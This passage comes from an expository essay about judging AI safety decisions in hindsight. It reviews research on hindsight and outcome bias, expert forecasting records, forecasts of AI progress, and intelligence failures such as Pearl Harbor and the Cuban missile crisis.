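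An error of this size could change the verdict on the invented lab, which estimated a 2% risk and skipped a precaution worth taking above 3.3%. Suppose careful analysts would also have said 2%, so the incident was bad luck. If knowing about the incident doubles its odds in the reviewer's mind, the reviewer will think careful analysts would have said about 3.9%. That is above the threshold, so hindsight bias will lead the reviewer to blame a faulty risk model for an irreducible surprise. The calculation is only an illustration, because Fischhoff's outcomes had average probabilities between 6% and 44%, and the doubling may not hold at 2%.

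Many later studies found the same bias. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The first, a 1991 analysis of 122 studies, concluded that the bias occurs under some conditions. The second, a 2004 analysis of 95 studies, identified factors that strengthen or weaken it.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalog of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants, who tried to ignore an outcome they knew. The failed replications were by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues in 2025. These failures suggest that the effect may not appear in every sample, but they are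 weak grounds for rejecting it because so many other studies have found it.

### Misremembered predictions

People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) studied predictions about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates, and 119 students did so.

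About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The proportion was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. Only 57% tended to make the opposite error, remembering too low a probability for events that hadn't happened, and that result could have been chance.

As a result, the students forgot how often events had surprised them. They believed that 10% of the outcomes they had originally called impossible had happened. Yet hardly any of the outcomes they later remembered calling unlikely had happened. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence discusses the same experiment and observes that intelligence analysts rarely appear very surprised by the events they follow.

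This error affects the first step of the substitution test, in which a reviewer asks what the lab itself believed. Suppose a manager wrote down an estimate of 2% before an incident but sincerely remembers it as 5% afterward. A reviewer who relies on the manager's memory will mistake the memory error for a bad choice, concluding that the manager knew the precaution was worth taking and skipped it anyway.

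Misremembering a forecast can also lead people to learn the wrong lesson from it. Fischhoff and Beyth describe someone who gave an event a 30% chance and later remembers saying 50%. This person may resolve to prepare better for anything with a 50% chance, and will be unprepared again when the next 30% event happens.

### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias changes the probability that a reviewer assigns to an event. Baron and Hershey tested whether an outcome also affects how people judge a decision when they already know the probability. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. On average, students rated his physician's decision to operate 0.85 when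 the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

Some participants might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description included. Baron and Hershey therefore repeated the experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the decision maker could not have had extra information about the outcome. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated a decision to gamble about 10 points higher if the gamble won than if the same gamble lost. They also rated a decision to decline a gamble about 5 points higher if the gamble would have lost than if it would have won.

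In another experiment, 111 students considered whether to let a fellow student make choices for them. The fellow student had already chosen twice between two decks of cards, one half red and the other an unknown mix, with $20 for drawing a red card. In one version, the fellow student tried the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching is sensible after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, but not after a red one. The student who lost both times had therefore made a better second choice than the student who won both times. Even so, 12 participants became less willing to let the losing student decide for them and 3 became more willing. For the winning student, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing.

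Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could copy a rating they had given to the other version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. Only 44 people said that outcomes shouldn't count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success, by 0.64 standard deviations. By contrast, seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked in their first experiment had said that outcomes shouldn't count. Some people therefore seem to show outcome bias because they fail to follow their own standard, and many others because their standard includes the outcome.

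In a retrospective, outcome bias leads reviewers to mistake bad luck for a bad choice. A reviewer may accept that 2% was the correct estimate and still condemn the lab for skipping the precaution. If the lab then replaces the person who made the decision, as participants in the card experiment were inclined to do, it may lose someone with good judgment.

### A precaution before and after a flood

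Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the kind of judgment that a safety retrospective requires. In their invented case, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to employ an operator in winter. The operator could raise the bridge to stop ice or debris from blocking the river and causing a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so by Learned Hand's rule the city should hire the operator if the annual chance of a flood was above 10%.

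The researchers played recordings of the evidence to 76 Stanford students. In one version, a planning committee was deciding whether to hire the operator, and 24% of the students who heard it wanted to. In the others, the city had decided against hiring one, a flood had damaged a bakery, and the owner was suing. The judge told the students to consider only the information available when the city made its decision, but 57% of these students still held the city liable.

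The experiment shows that estimates made in foresight and hindsight differ, but it doesn't show which were wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet, in which case the students who knew about the flood might have been closer to the truth. The evidence in the case gives the city some support, because the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and a flood also required something to block the bridge. To tell whether hindsight is distorting an estimate or correcting it, a reviewer of a real incident needs a similar record of how often such events happen.

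The students' probabilities may not explain their verdicts either. Those who held the city liable put the annual chance of a flood at 17.8% on average, not much higher than the 15.9% from those who wanted to hire an operator in advance. Some may have first decided whether the city was to blame and then picked a probability above or below 10% to match. A reviewer who does this has outcome bias, but the written report will make it look like hindsight bias.

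### Expert reviewers

Professionals also let outcomes affect their judgments, even in their own field. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers didn't know the purpose of the study. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the proportion of "appropriate" ratings for the care by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change increased it by 28. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

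Every case involved some injury, so the study measured the effect of the outcome's severity, not the effect of knowing that something had gone wrong. It suggests that a company reviewing two identical mistakes may judge its assessors much more harshly for the one that happened to cause more damage.

A team reviewing an AI incident differs from the participants in all these experiments. The anesthesiologists rated the cases independently, and most of the other participants were students with nothing at stake. Kamin and Rachlinski wrote in 1995 that nobody knew how group discussion affects hindsight bias. A review team may also spend weeks gathering new evidence. Its members may want to protect colleagues or to excuse their own mistakes, as many experts do when their forecasts fail. These motives could outweigh hindsight bias and make the verdict too lenient.

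Researchers also have no direct way to measure how far such a team is from the truth. Fischhoff points out that nobody can say what the correct probability of a unique event was, so the hindsight experiments can only compare people who know the outcome with people who don't. The experiments are better evidence of the error's direction than of its size, so a lab can't assume that the 10.8-point shift applies to its own review of a danger that everyone had put at one in a thousand.

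### When an outcome is good evidence

Ignoring outcomes altogether would also be a mistake. *Hindsight Evidence* discusses *Sherrod v. Berry*, an American case in which a police officer shot an unarmed driver who had reached into his coat. Most of the judges on the appeals court thought the jury shouldn't hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer hadn't known it when he fired. The dissenting judges replied that this fact could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer's description. The essay argues that an outcome is relevant evidence if it is more likely under one side's account than under the other's.

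Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab ignored an internal warning. If it did, the chance of an incident was 20%, and otherwise it was 2%. After an incident, the probability that the lab ignored a warning rises from 10% to 53%, which is a good reason to search its messages. If the reviewer then obtains a complete record and finds no warning, the incident is no longer evidence that the lab ignored one. Baron and Hershey's participants also had all the information that the decision maker had, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from its outcome.

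Fischhoff and Beyth give an example in which an outcome should change an estimate. Somebody draws balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, putting each one back. The first four balls are two red and two blue, and the fifth is blue. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the chance of drawing blue was 50% before the fifth draw and is 57% after it. 57% is the right estimate for the sixth draw, but a person who said 50% before the fifth made no mistake.

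In a retrospective, the lab should use the incident to update its estimate for the next release, but judge the old estimate by the evidence available at the time. Hindsight bias leads people to judge the old estimate by the new one.

### What reduces the biases

Telling people to be unbiased has little effect. Kamin and Rachlinski review earlier experiments in which researchers urged participants to try harder, rewarded them for unbiased answers or warned them about hindsight bias, all without success. The table compares the effects of two instructions with the effect of not telling participants the outcome.

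| Remedy | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people to ignore the outcome (Fischhoff) | Probability 10.8 points higher | Probability 9.2 points higher |
| Telling jurors to consider other outcomes (Kamin and Rachlinski) | 57.7% against the city | 56.0% against the city |
| Presenting the case before any flood (Kamin and Rachlinski) | 57% against the city | 24% for hiring an operator |

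Considering other possible outcomes can work better than it did for these jurors. In earlier studies that reduced hindsight bias, participants had to give reasons why another outcome might have occurred or list facts that supported it. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their instruction failed because the jurors only had to imagine alternatives. They call the earlier improvements limited and say that no known technique removed the bias completely. Someone reviewing an AI incident should therefore write down how the same evidence could have preceded an uneventful release. There is less evidence on reducing outcome bias, but Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people showed less of it when their attention was drawn to the decision makers' intentions before they rated a decision.

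Hiding the outcome is more dependable, because it can't influence reviewers who don't know it. A commentary hosted by AHRQ, the US government's health care research agency, recommends that an independent panel review diagnostic mistakes by examining how the doctors reached their diagnosis, without being told the result. It notes that radiologists who know what happened to a patient interpret chest X-rays differently from those who don't.

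Reviewers who aren't told the outcome can often guess it, because companies seldom investigate a decision that went well. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the same problem with hiding an accident from a jury. A lab could make guessing harder by giving reviewers the case along with others that ended without an incident. Hiding the outcome also removes any legitimate evidence it provides, so reviewers should learn it after recording their first verdict.

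Records from before the incident correct for faulty memory, but only if reviewers consult them. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no predictions before Nixon's trips what they would have predicted. Their answers showed much the same bias as the memories of students who had written predictions down, so making a forecast did little to protect people from misremembering it. The researchers could detect the error because they had kept the original questionnaires.

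A written estimate shows what the assessors reported. To work out what careful analysts would have concluded, a reviewer also needs to know what evidence the assessors had and how important they thought each item was, so the record should include both. A reviewer with only a list of facts could change their view of which ones mattered after learning the outcome, as Fischhoff's students did.

### Accountability for process and for outcomes

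A company can also influence its assessors' judgments by choosing whether to hold them accountable for how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or for whether it was right (outcome accountability). Outcome bias is a reason to prefer process accountability, since a person held accountable for a single outcome may be blamed for bad luck. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews psychological experiments that emphasize the benefits of process accountability, but also finds blind spots in this research. It describes a tradeoff in which process accountability gives managers more control over decisions, while outcome accountability encourages innovation.

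Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, found long-term benefits in holding people accountable for outcomes. They ran a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people and randomly assigned them to answer for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. In one analysis that used a rescaled Brier score, forecasters accountable for process scored 0.098 worse than those accountable for outcomes, a difference about as large as the benefit of working in a team (0.095). Forecasters accountable for both scored 0.037 worse than the outcome group, a difference small enough to be chance.

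These results are compatible with the experiments on outcome bias. A tournament scores forecasters on many questions, so much of the luck averages out, while a decision to release an AI system may have only one outcome that matters. The dissertation *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017) found that accountability generally didn't improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made it worse. Philip Tetlock, one of Chang's co-authors, supervised the dissertation.

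An AI company could therefore hold assessors accountable for accuracy when they make frequent forecasts that it can check, such as how many forbidden actions a monitor will block next month. For rare and serious risks, it could hold them accountable for how they gathered and weighed the evidence.

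## What forecasting records show about the sources of error

The students and anesthesiologists in those experiments judged other people's decisions. People explaining their own mistakes know more about what they were thinking, but they also have a stake in the answer. For almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions and their explanations when the predictions failed. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

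### How mistaken experts defended themselves

Tetlock asked about 280 experts to rate the likelihood of three possible outcomes of a political or economic event, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. They made about 28,000 predictions. According to Cato Unbound, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a formula that always predicted more of the same. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of the book, adds that experts did no better in their own fields than outside them. The economist Bryan Caplan thought the comparison with random guessing was too harsh, because Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, which made random guesses more accurate.

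Experts whose predictions had failed gave seven main defences. Each implies a cause, if the claim is true.

| Defence | The expert's claim | Implied cause |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions not met | The forecast assumed something that didn't happen | Unknown factor |
| Outside shock | An event outside the theory changed the result | Unknown factor |
| Almost right | The predicted outcome very nearly happened | Chance |
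| Unlikely event | The forecast allowed for this outcome, and it happened | Chance |
| Unpredictable politics | Nobody can forecast such things | Unfindable factor or chance |
| Right but early | The predicted outcome is still on its way | Faulty risk model, but only in its timing |
| Right mistake | It was safer to err in this direction | Choice, which the expert defends as sound |

Five of the seven defences place the cause outside the expert's judgment. "Right but early" concedes only a small error.

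People who use the "right mistake" defence confuse an estimate with a decision. Suppose the invented lab believes the risk of an incident is 2% but reports 5%, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Its threshold of 3.3% already accounts for an incident costing 30 times as much as the precaution. By raising the estimate as well, the lab counts the higher cost of an incident twice and takes a precaution that isn't worth taking.

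Tetlock checked whether experts whose predictions had come true used the same defences. They had as much opportunity to do so, since an outside shock may be the only reason a prediction came true, and a correct prediction may have come very close to failing. But they endorsed the defences less than the mistaken experts did. Tetlock had summed up the pattern in the subtitle of a 1998 paper, "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right". Collins notes that experts who claimed a near miss for themselves almost never granted one to others.

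This difference is stronger evidence against some defences than others. Suppose shocks occur in 20% of cases, and an expert is right 80% of the time without a shock and 40% of the time with one. Shocks will have occurred in 43% of the expert's wrong predictions and 11% of the right ones, so an honest expert would cite a shock about four times as often after a wrong prediction as after a right one. But politics is equally unpredictable whether or not a forecast comes true, so an expert who says so only after a failed forecast is probably making an excuse. According to Collins, experts who began the study confident in their forecasting sounded by the end like radical skeptics about whether anyone could forecast at all.

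The least accurate experts were those Tetlock called hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything. The more accurate foxes combined many smaller ideas and changed their minds more readily. Tetlock tried changing the scoring to give the experts credit for their defences, but no adjustment closed the gap between the two groups, so the hedgehogs' defences can't explain why they did worse.

An expert who accepts one of these defences has no reason to repair the faulty model. Tetlock compared how far experts changed their beliefs after a surprise with how far they should have under Bayes' rule, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory, and an event has a 20% chance of happening if the theory is true and 60% if it is false. If the event happens, the expert's confidence in the theory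 should fall to 57%. A typical fox would lower it only to about 66%, and a typical hedgehog to 76%.

Long experience with a subject can make this worse. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock described an experiment in which a picture of a dog took shape over fifteen steps. People who began watching at step eight recognized the dog sooner than those who had watched from the start, because the early viewers had already formed misleading ideas. An assessor who has followed an AI system since its first tests could have the same difficulty, which is a reason to include a newcomer in the review.

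A reviewer can't test any of these defences if the original forecast was vague. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean any probability from 10% to 90%, depending on the context. A lab that wrote "an incident might happen" can claim to have been right whatever happens. A dated question with a stated probability rules out the "right but early" defence, and a lab can deal with "conditions not met" by writing down the conditions in advance.

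Tetlock's experts also made an error that could produce false alarms. He asked some of them whether Canada would break up, then split the question into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and economic downturns. The probabilities for the simple question added up to 100%, as they should, but those for the scenarios added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes. Correcting the totals afterward didn't restore the foxes' accuracy, which fell to the hedgehogs' level. A lab that estimates the risk from each of nine pathways to harm and adds up the results may also overestimate the total. It could check by asking a second group to estimate the overall risk directly.

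### Noise, bias and information

Collins also reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than the forecasts of 95% of individual hedgehogs. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, so much of each hedgehog's error was peculiar to that person. Researchers can measure this with the BIN model, which divides forecasting errors into bias, missing information and noise.

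Satopää and colleagues applied it to a series of forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers answered hundreds of questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The organizers tried three ways to improve their accuracy:

- Training: a tutorial on probability advised people to start from how often similar events happen, average several sources and avoid common biases.
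- Teaming: forecasters could discuss questions and see their teammates' predictions.
- Tracking: each year the organizers picked out the most accurate 2%, called them "superforecasters" and put them in teams together.

The table shows how much each method reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score, for forecasts made 30 days before the outcome was known. The last column gives the share of the total improvement that came from less noise.

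| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training individuals | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 89% |
| Training teams | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 82% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 8.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 59% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 45% |
| Superforecasters compared with trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% | 51% |

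Two of the researchers told Knowledge at Wharton that, as a rule of thumb, half of superforecasters' advantage over regular forecasters comes from less noise, a quarter from less bias and a quarter from more information. In the published figures, less noise also accounts for about half of the advantage, but less bias accounts for more of the rest than better information does.

The results surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to reduce bias. They suspect that it instead helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers. Someone who understands that 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 90% only 9 to 1, is less likely to use the two figures interchangeably. Teams helped partly by catching slips, such as typing 20% instead of 80%.

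The BIN analysis attributes superforecasters' accuracy more to consistency than to noticing clues that other people missed, the skill they were known for. They had more information than ordinary trained teams, at 0.60 compared with 0.44 on a scale where 1 is omniscience. But their noise was less than half as high, at 0.28 compared with 0.65.

Most groups also had a bias toward predicting change. About 19% of the events involved a change from the status quo, but someone who knew only that rate and had the bias of untrained individuals would have forecast 33%. Superforecasters had almost no bias on average.

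The researchers assigned people to training and teams at random, so those methods probably caused the improvements. Superforecasters were selected for their past accuracy, so their results reflect both the effect of working together and the ability they already had. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that "noise" could include systematic errors that their model doesn't capture, though they tested it on simulated and experimental data to make this less likely.

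If noise is as common in AI companies as in forecasting, reviewers will tend to miss it, because a biased assessor or an ignored warning is a more satisfying explanation for an incident than random variation between assessors. A lab can look for noise by giving the same file to several assessors who work separately. If their estimates run from 1% to 8% and the precaution is worth taking above 3.3%, the decision depended on who was assigned the case, so replacing the assessor who got it wrong would achieve little.

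The proportions may be different for AI safety. The tournament questions were about fairly common events a month away, which forecasters could read about in the news. Forecasts made further ahead had more bias and less information. Tetlock said in his Edge class that hardly anyone forecasting five years ahead does better than chance or simple extrapolation.

### A record that includes the successes

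In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked whether intelligence analysts are usually overconfident, as their agencies' well-known failures might suggest. They scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, including those that nobody had reason to investigate.

The analysts were very good at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, which *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* describes as much better than earlier research had found. In Murphy's terms, resolution was about three quarters of uncertainty, compared with 11% in the invented record of 100 safety judgments.

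The analysts erred mainly by being underconfident, giving probabilities that were too close to 50%. An underconfident analyst might give a 75% chance to events that happen 90% of the time. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes substantially reduced the underconfidence by mathematically shifting the forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

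A reviewer who examined only famous failures would have told analysts to be less confident. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticizes agencies for warning analysts about overconfidence while virtually ignoring underconfidence and noise. Analysts who respond by hedging more will give decision makers less useful forecasts. An AI company could make the same mistake if it told its assessors to be less confident after every incident without checking how their other estimates had turned out.

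The Canadian results don't show that intelligence analysts are better forecasters than Tetlock's experts. The analysts made these forecasts in their ordinary reports, so they had some choice about what to predict, while Tetlock chose the questions for his experts. The analysts also answered to superiors and readers, and this greater accountability may have improved their work.

### Forecasts of AI progress

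In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, held a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks to humanity. In 2025, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the questions that already had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. This table shows the average probability each group gave to the results that occurred.

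| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025. The forecasters overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

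Later forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts in a survey with scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. For OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, they predicted 60%. Epoch AI called this fairly close based on a result of 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the error. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

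Forecasters erred in both directions about 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they underestimated how much AI companies' revenue would grow but overestimated how much public attention AI would get.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts covering 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had expected faster progress than most people and still underestimated it.

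The superforecasters' record on AI is striking because they had shown almost no bias in the intelligence tournaments. They may have learned to expect little change, which usually worked in politics but not in a field where change was normal. If so, their risk model was faulty for AI. A lab should therefore be cautious about treating a good record in another field as a reason to trust an assessor's judgment of AI.

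### One surprise or many

So many errors in one direction suggest that the forecasters shared a faulty model, but how strongly they suggest it depends on how many of the errors were independent. The four AI results in the 2022 tournament all depended on progress in large language models, so one unexpected advance could have caused all four misses.

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the results depended completely on one development, that chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely result. For the experts, the corresponding figures are about 1 in 500 and 8.6%.

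Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% belief that a group's model was faulty, and thinks a good model would have given the four results together a 30% chance. The reviewer's belief should then change as follows:

| Group | If the results were independent | If one development drove them all |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 99.96% | 77% |
| Experts | 97% | 47% |

The second column is the lower limit for each group, because complete dependence gives the four results the highest joint probability that the individual probabilities allow. The case against the superforecasters' model is fairly strong under either assumption, since 2.3% was a low probability for even a single surprise. The experts may have had a reasonable model and been surprised by one unlikely development. Both conclusions depend on the assumed 30%. If a good model in 2022 would have given the four results only a 5% chance,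 the figures in the second column would be 35% and 13%.

A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly dependence reduces the evidence. If n forecasting errors are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of r, their average is only as informative as the average of this many independent errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.1, 20 questions count as about seven independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as about two, and adding more questions can never raise the total above two. Asking more people about the same events doesn't add independent outcomes. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce* analyzed 773 forecasts about attempts to repeat cancer studies. The average Brier score was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. But the forecasts concerned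 only five studies, and all five attempts failed. The experts were clearly too optimistic about those five, but this is limited evidence of how well they would forecast other studies.

Clinical trials give a better test because whether one trial finishes on time usually has little to do with whether another does. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* found that the scientists in charge gave their trials an average 72.2% chance of closing on time, but only 13.4% did. They gave themselves a 78.8% chance of recruiting enough patients, but only 42.7% succeeded. A single surprise can't easily explain errors this large across many trials. But we can't tell from these figures whether the scientists believed their forecasts or had an incentive to sound optimistic.

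The IARPA tournaments covered subjects as different as bond yields, Ebola and Arctic sea ice, so Satopää and colleagues could treat the questions as roughly independent. Reviewers of AI forecasts can't assume this without checking. They should first group questions whose answers depended on the same development, then count each group as little more than one test. The forecasters' written reasons can then show whether they had considered the development behind each group of misses.

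Later rounds of forecasts also help distinguish the explanations. After an unexpected advance, people with a sound method should raise their forecasts, and their next errors should go in both directions. The benchmark forecasts for 2025 fit this fairly well. Todd's results suggest that superforecasters and the public hadn't adjusted enough, which points to a faulty model because they already knew about the 2022 surprise. This is weaker evidence than two separate failures would be, since Todd's 18 months include much of 2025 and a further acceleration could have caused many of the new misses at once.

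### From capabilities to danger

Predicting what an AI system will be able to do is only part of judging how dangerous it is. Suppose the invented lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its next system could break into the company's network unaided, and a 20% chance of a serious incident if it can. It therefore estimates the risk at 10% × 20%, or 2%. If the chance of the capability was really 50%, the risk was 10%, and the lab should have taken the precaution. But if the lab also underestimated how well its monitoring works, and the chance of an incident given the capability was only 4%, then the risk was still 2%. The two errors would cancel out, and someone who reviewed only the capability forecast would wrongly conclude that the safety judgment was bad.

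In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The experts had been less wrong about AI progress, but that doesn't show that their estimate of the danger was better. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how high they put the long-term risks. The disagreement about extinction may depend on things the benchmarks don't test, such as whether people will be able to control very capable systems.

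Forecasts of danger are much harder to score than forecasts of capability, because benchmark results appear every few weeks, while serious incidents are rare and precautions may prevent them. A long record of capability forecasts can therefore show noise and bias in an assessor's predictions of progress, but not whether the assessor overestimates or underestimates harm.

Capability forecasts matter most directly when a company's rules require stronger safeguards at a certain level of ability. A company that expects to reach that level in two years and reaches it in one may not have the safeguards ready. The Cybench error is the kind to watch for, since hacking is one of the abilities such rules cover. A company that finds its forecasts are repeatedly too low can prepare its safeguards earlier without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

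## Case studies of intelligence failure

A forecasting record can show how often assessors were wrong and in which direction, but rarely why they misjudged a particular danger. A case study can show why, because the reviewers read the original files and question the people involved. Many of the best-documented cases concern intelligence agencies, whose analysts estimate foreign governments' capabilities and intentions, often from scattered and deliberately misleading evidence. Governments have repeatedly investigated these agencies' worst mistakes.

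### Pearl Harbor, 1941

American officials expected war with Japan in late 1941, but they thought it would begin in Southeast Asia. On December 7, Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages, including one from September that asked the consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in which part of the harbor.

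Official inquiries failed to settle why nobody had acted on such clues. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known explanation in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She distinguished signals, or clues to what an enemy is about to do, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. The message about the harbor looks like an obvious signal now, but Japan was also asking about ships in other ports. Wohlstetter concluded that officials had enough relevant evidence but could not pick it out in advance from so much irrelevant evidence. Her "noise" is a property of the evidence, while noise in the BIN model is variation in people's judgments.

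In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis, who reviewed two later failures for the US government, applies the same idea to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Investigators found that some of the hijackers had attended flying schools, which seems an obvious warning in retrospect. Jervis argues that if the terrorists had used trucks full of chemicals instead, investigators would have found equally alarming reports about truck-driving schools. A reviewer who finds a warning in the files should therefore count the similar warnings that came to nothing before concluding that careful analysts would have acted on it.

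### Cuba, 1962

On September 19, 1962, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate of why the Soviet Union was sending so many weapons to Cuba. They judged that the Soviets mainly wanted to deter an American attack on Fidel Castro's government. They thought the Soviets were unlikely to install medium- or intermediate-range missiles there, because doing so would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On October 14, an American spy plane photographed missile sites on the island.

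Sherman Kent, who led the CIA office that produced the estimate, admitted in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that the conclusion was wrong but defended the reasoning. The analysts had no direct evidence of missiles. The CIA's inspector general later found only eight relevant reports among more than a thousand from observers in Cuba. Kent thought that two or three of the eight should have caused alarm, but none of those had arrived by September 19. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved ground observers wrong.

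Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed that these leaders knew how strongly Americans felt about Cuba and would see installing missiles there as a reckless mistake. Kent argued that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had made the mistake, and that no method can reliably predict when an opponent will make one. "We were not brought up to underestimate our enemies," he wrote. Kent felt partly vindicated when the Soviets backed down on October 28, because the analysts had correctly predicted how the United States would react.

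Kent's own account gives some reason to doubt his defense that Khrushchev's decision was unfindable. He distinguished facts that somebody knows but the analysts don't, such as the number of Soviet bombers, from questions nobody can answer yet, such as what a government will decide next year. The Soviets had chosen to send the missiles months before the estimate, so by September the decision was a secret that a spy might have discovered. They worked hard to keep it, for example by giving winter clothing to some of the units bound for Cuba to hide the destination from them (Heitchue, 2022).

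Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, found no sign in Kent's account of the estimate that anyone had tested the assumption that Soviet leaders understood American anger about Castro. Checking it might have led the analysts to qualify their prediction, or the US government to state its position to the Soviets more clearly. Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the Cold War, blames a lack of "estimative empathy", meaning that analysts didn't appreciate how much the Soviets wanted the missiles for defense and deterrence. The analysts had identified deterrence as the purpose of the buildup but, as Kent conceded, didn't consider that the Soviets might see missiles as a stronger deterrent.

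One person, CIA director John McCone, did predict the missiles, telling officials on August 10 that the Soviets would take the risk. His prediction shows that someone could reach the right answer at the time, but not that the evidence favored it, since people can guess correctly from weak evidence. Kent's defense is therefore stronger for the analysts' judgment that missiles were unlikely than for their failure to flag the assumption behind it.

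The failed prediction did less damage than it might have because American spy flights found the missiles. Garthoff points out that the discovery came in time for President Kennedy to force their withdrawal.

### Israel, 1973 and 2023

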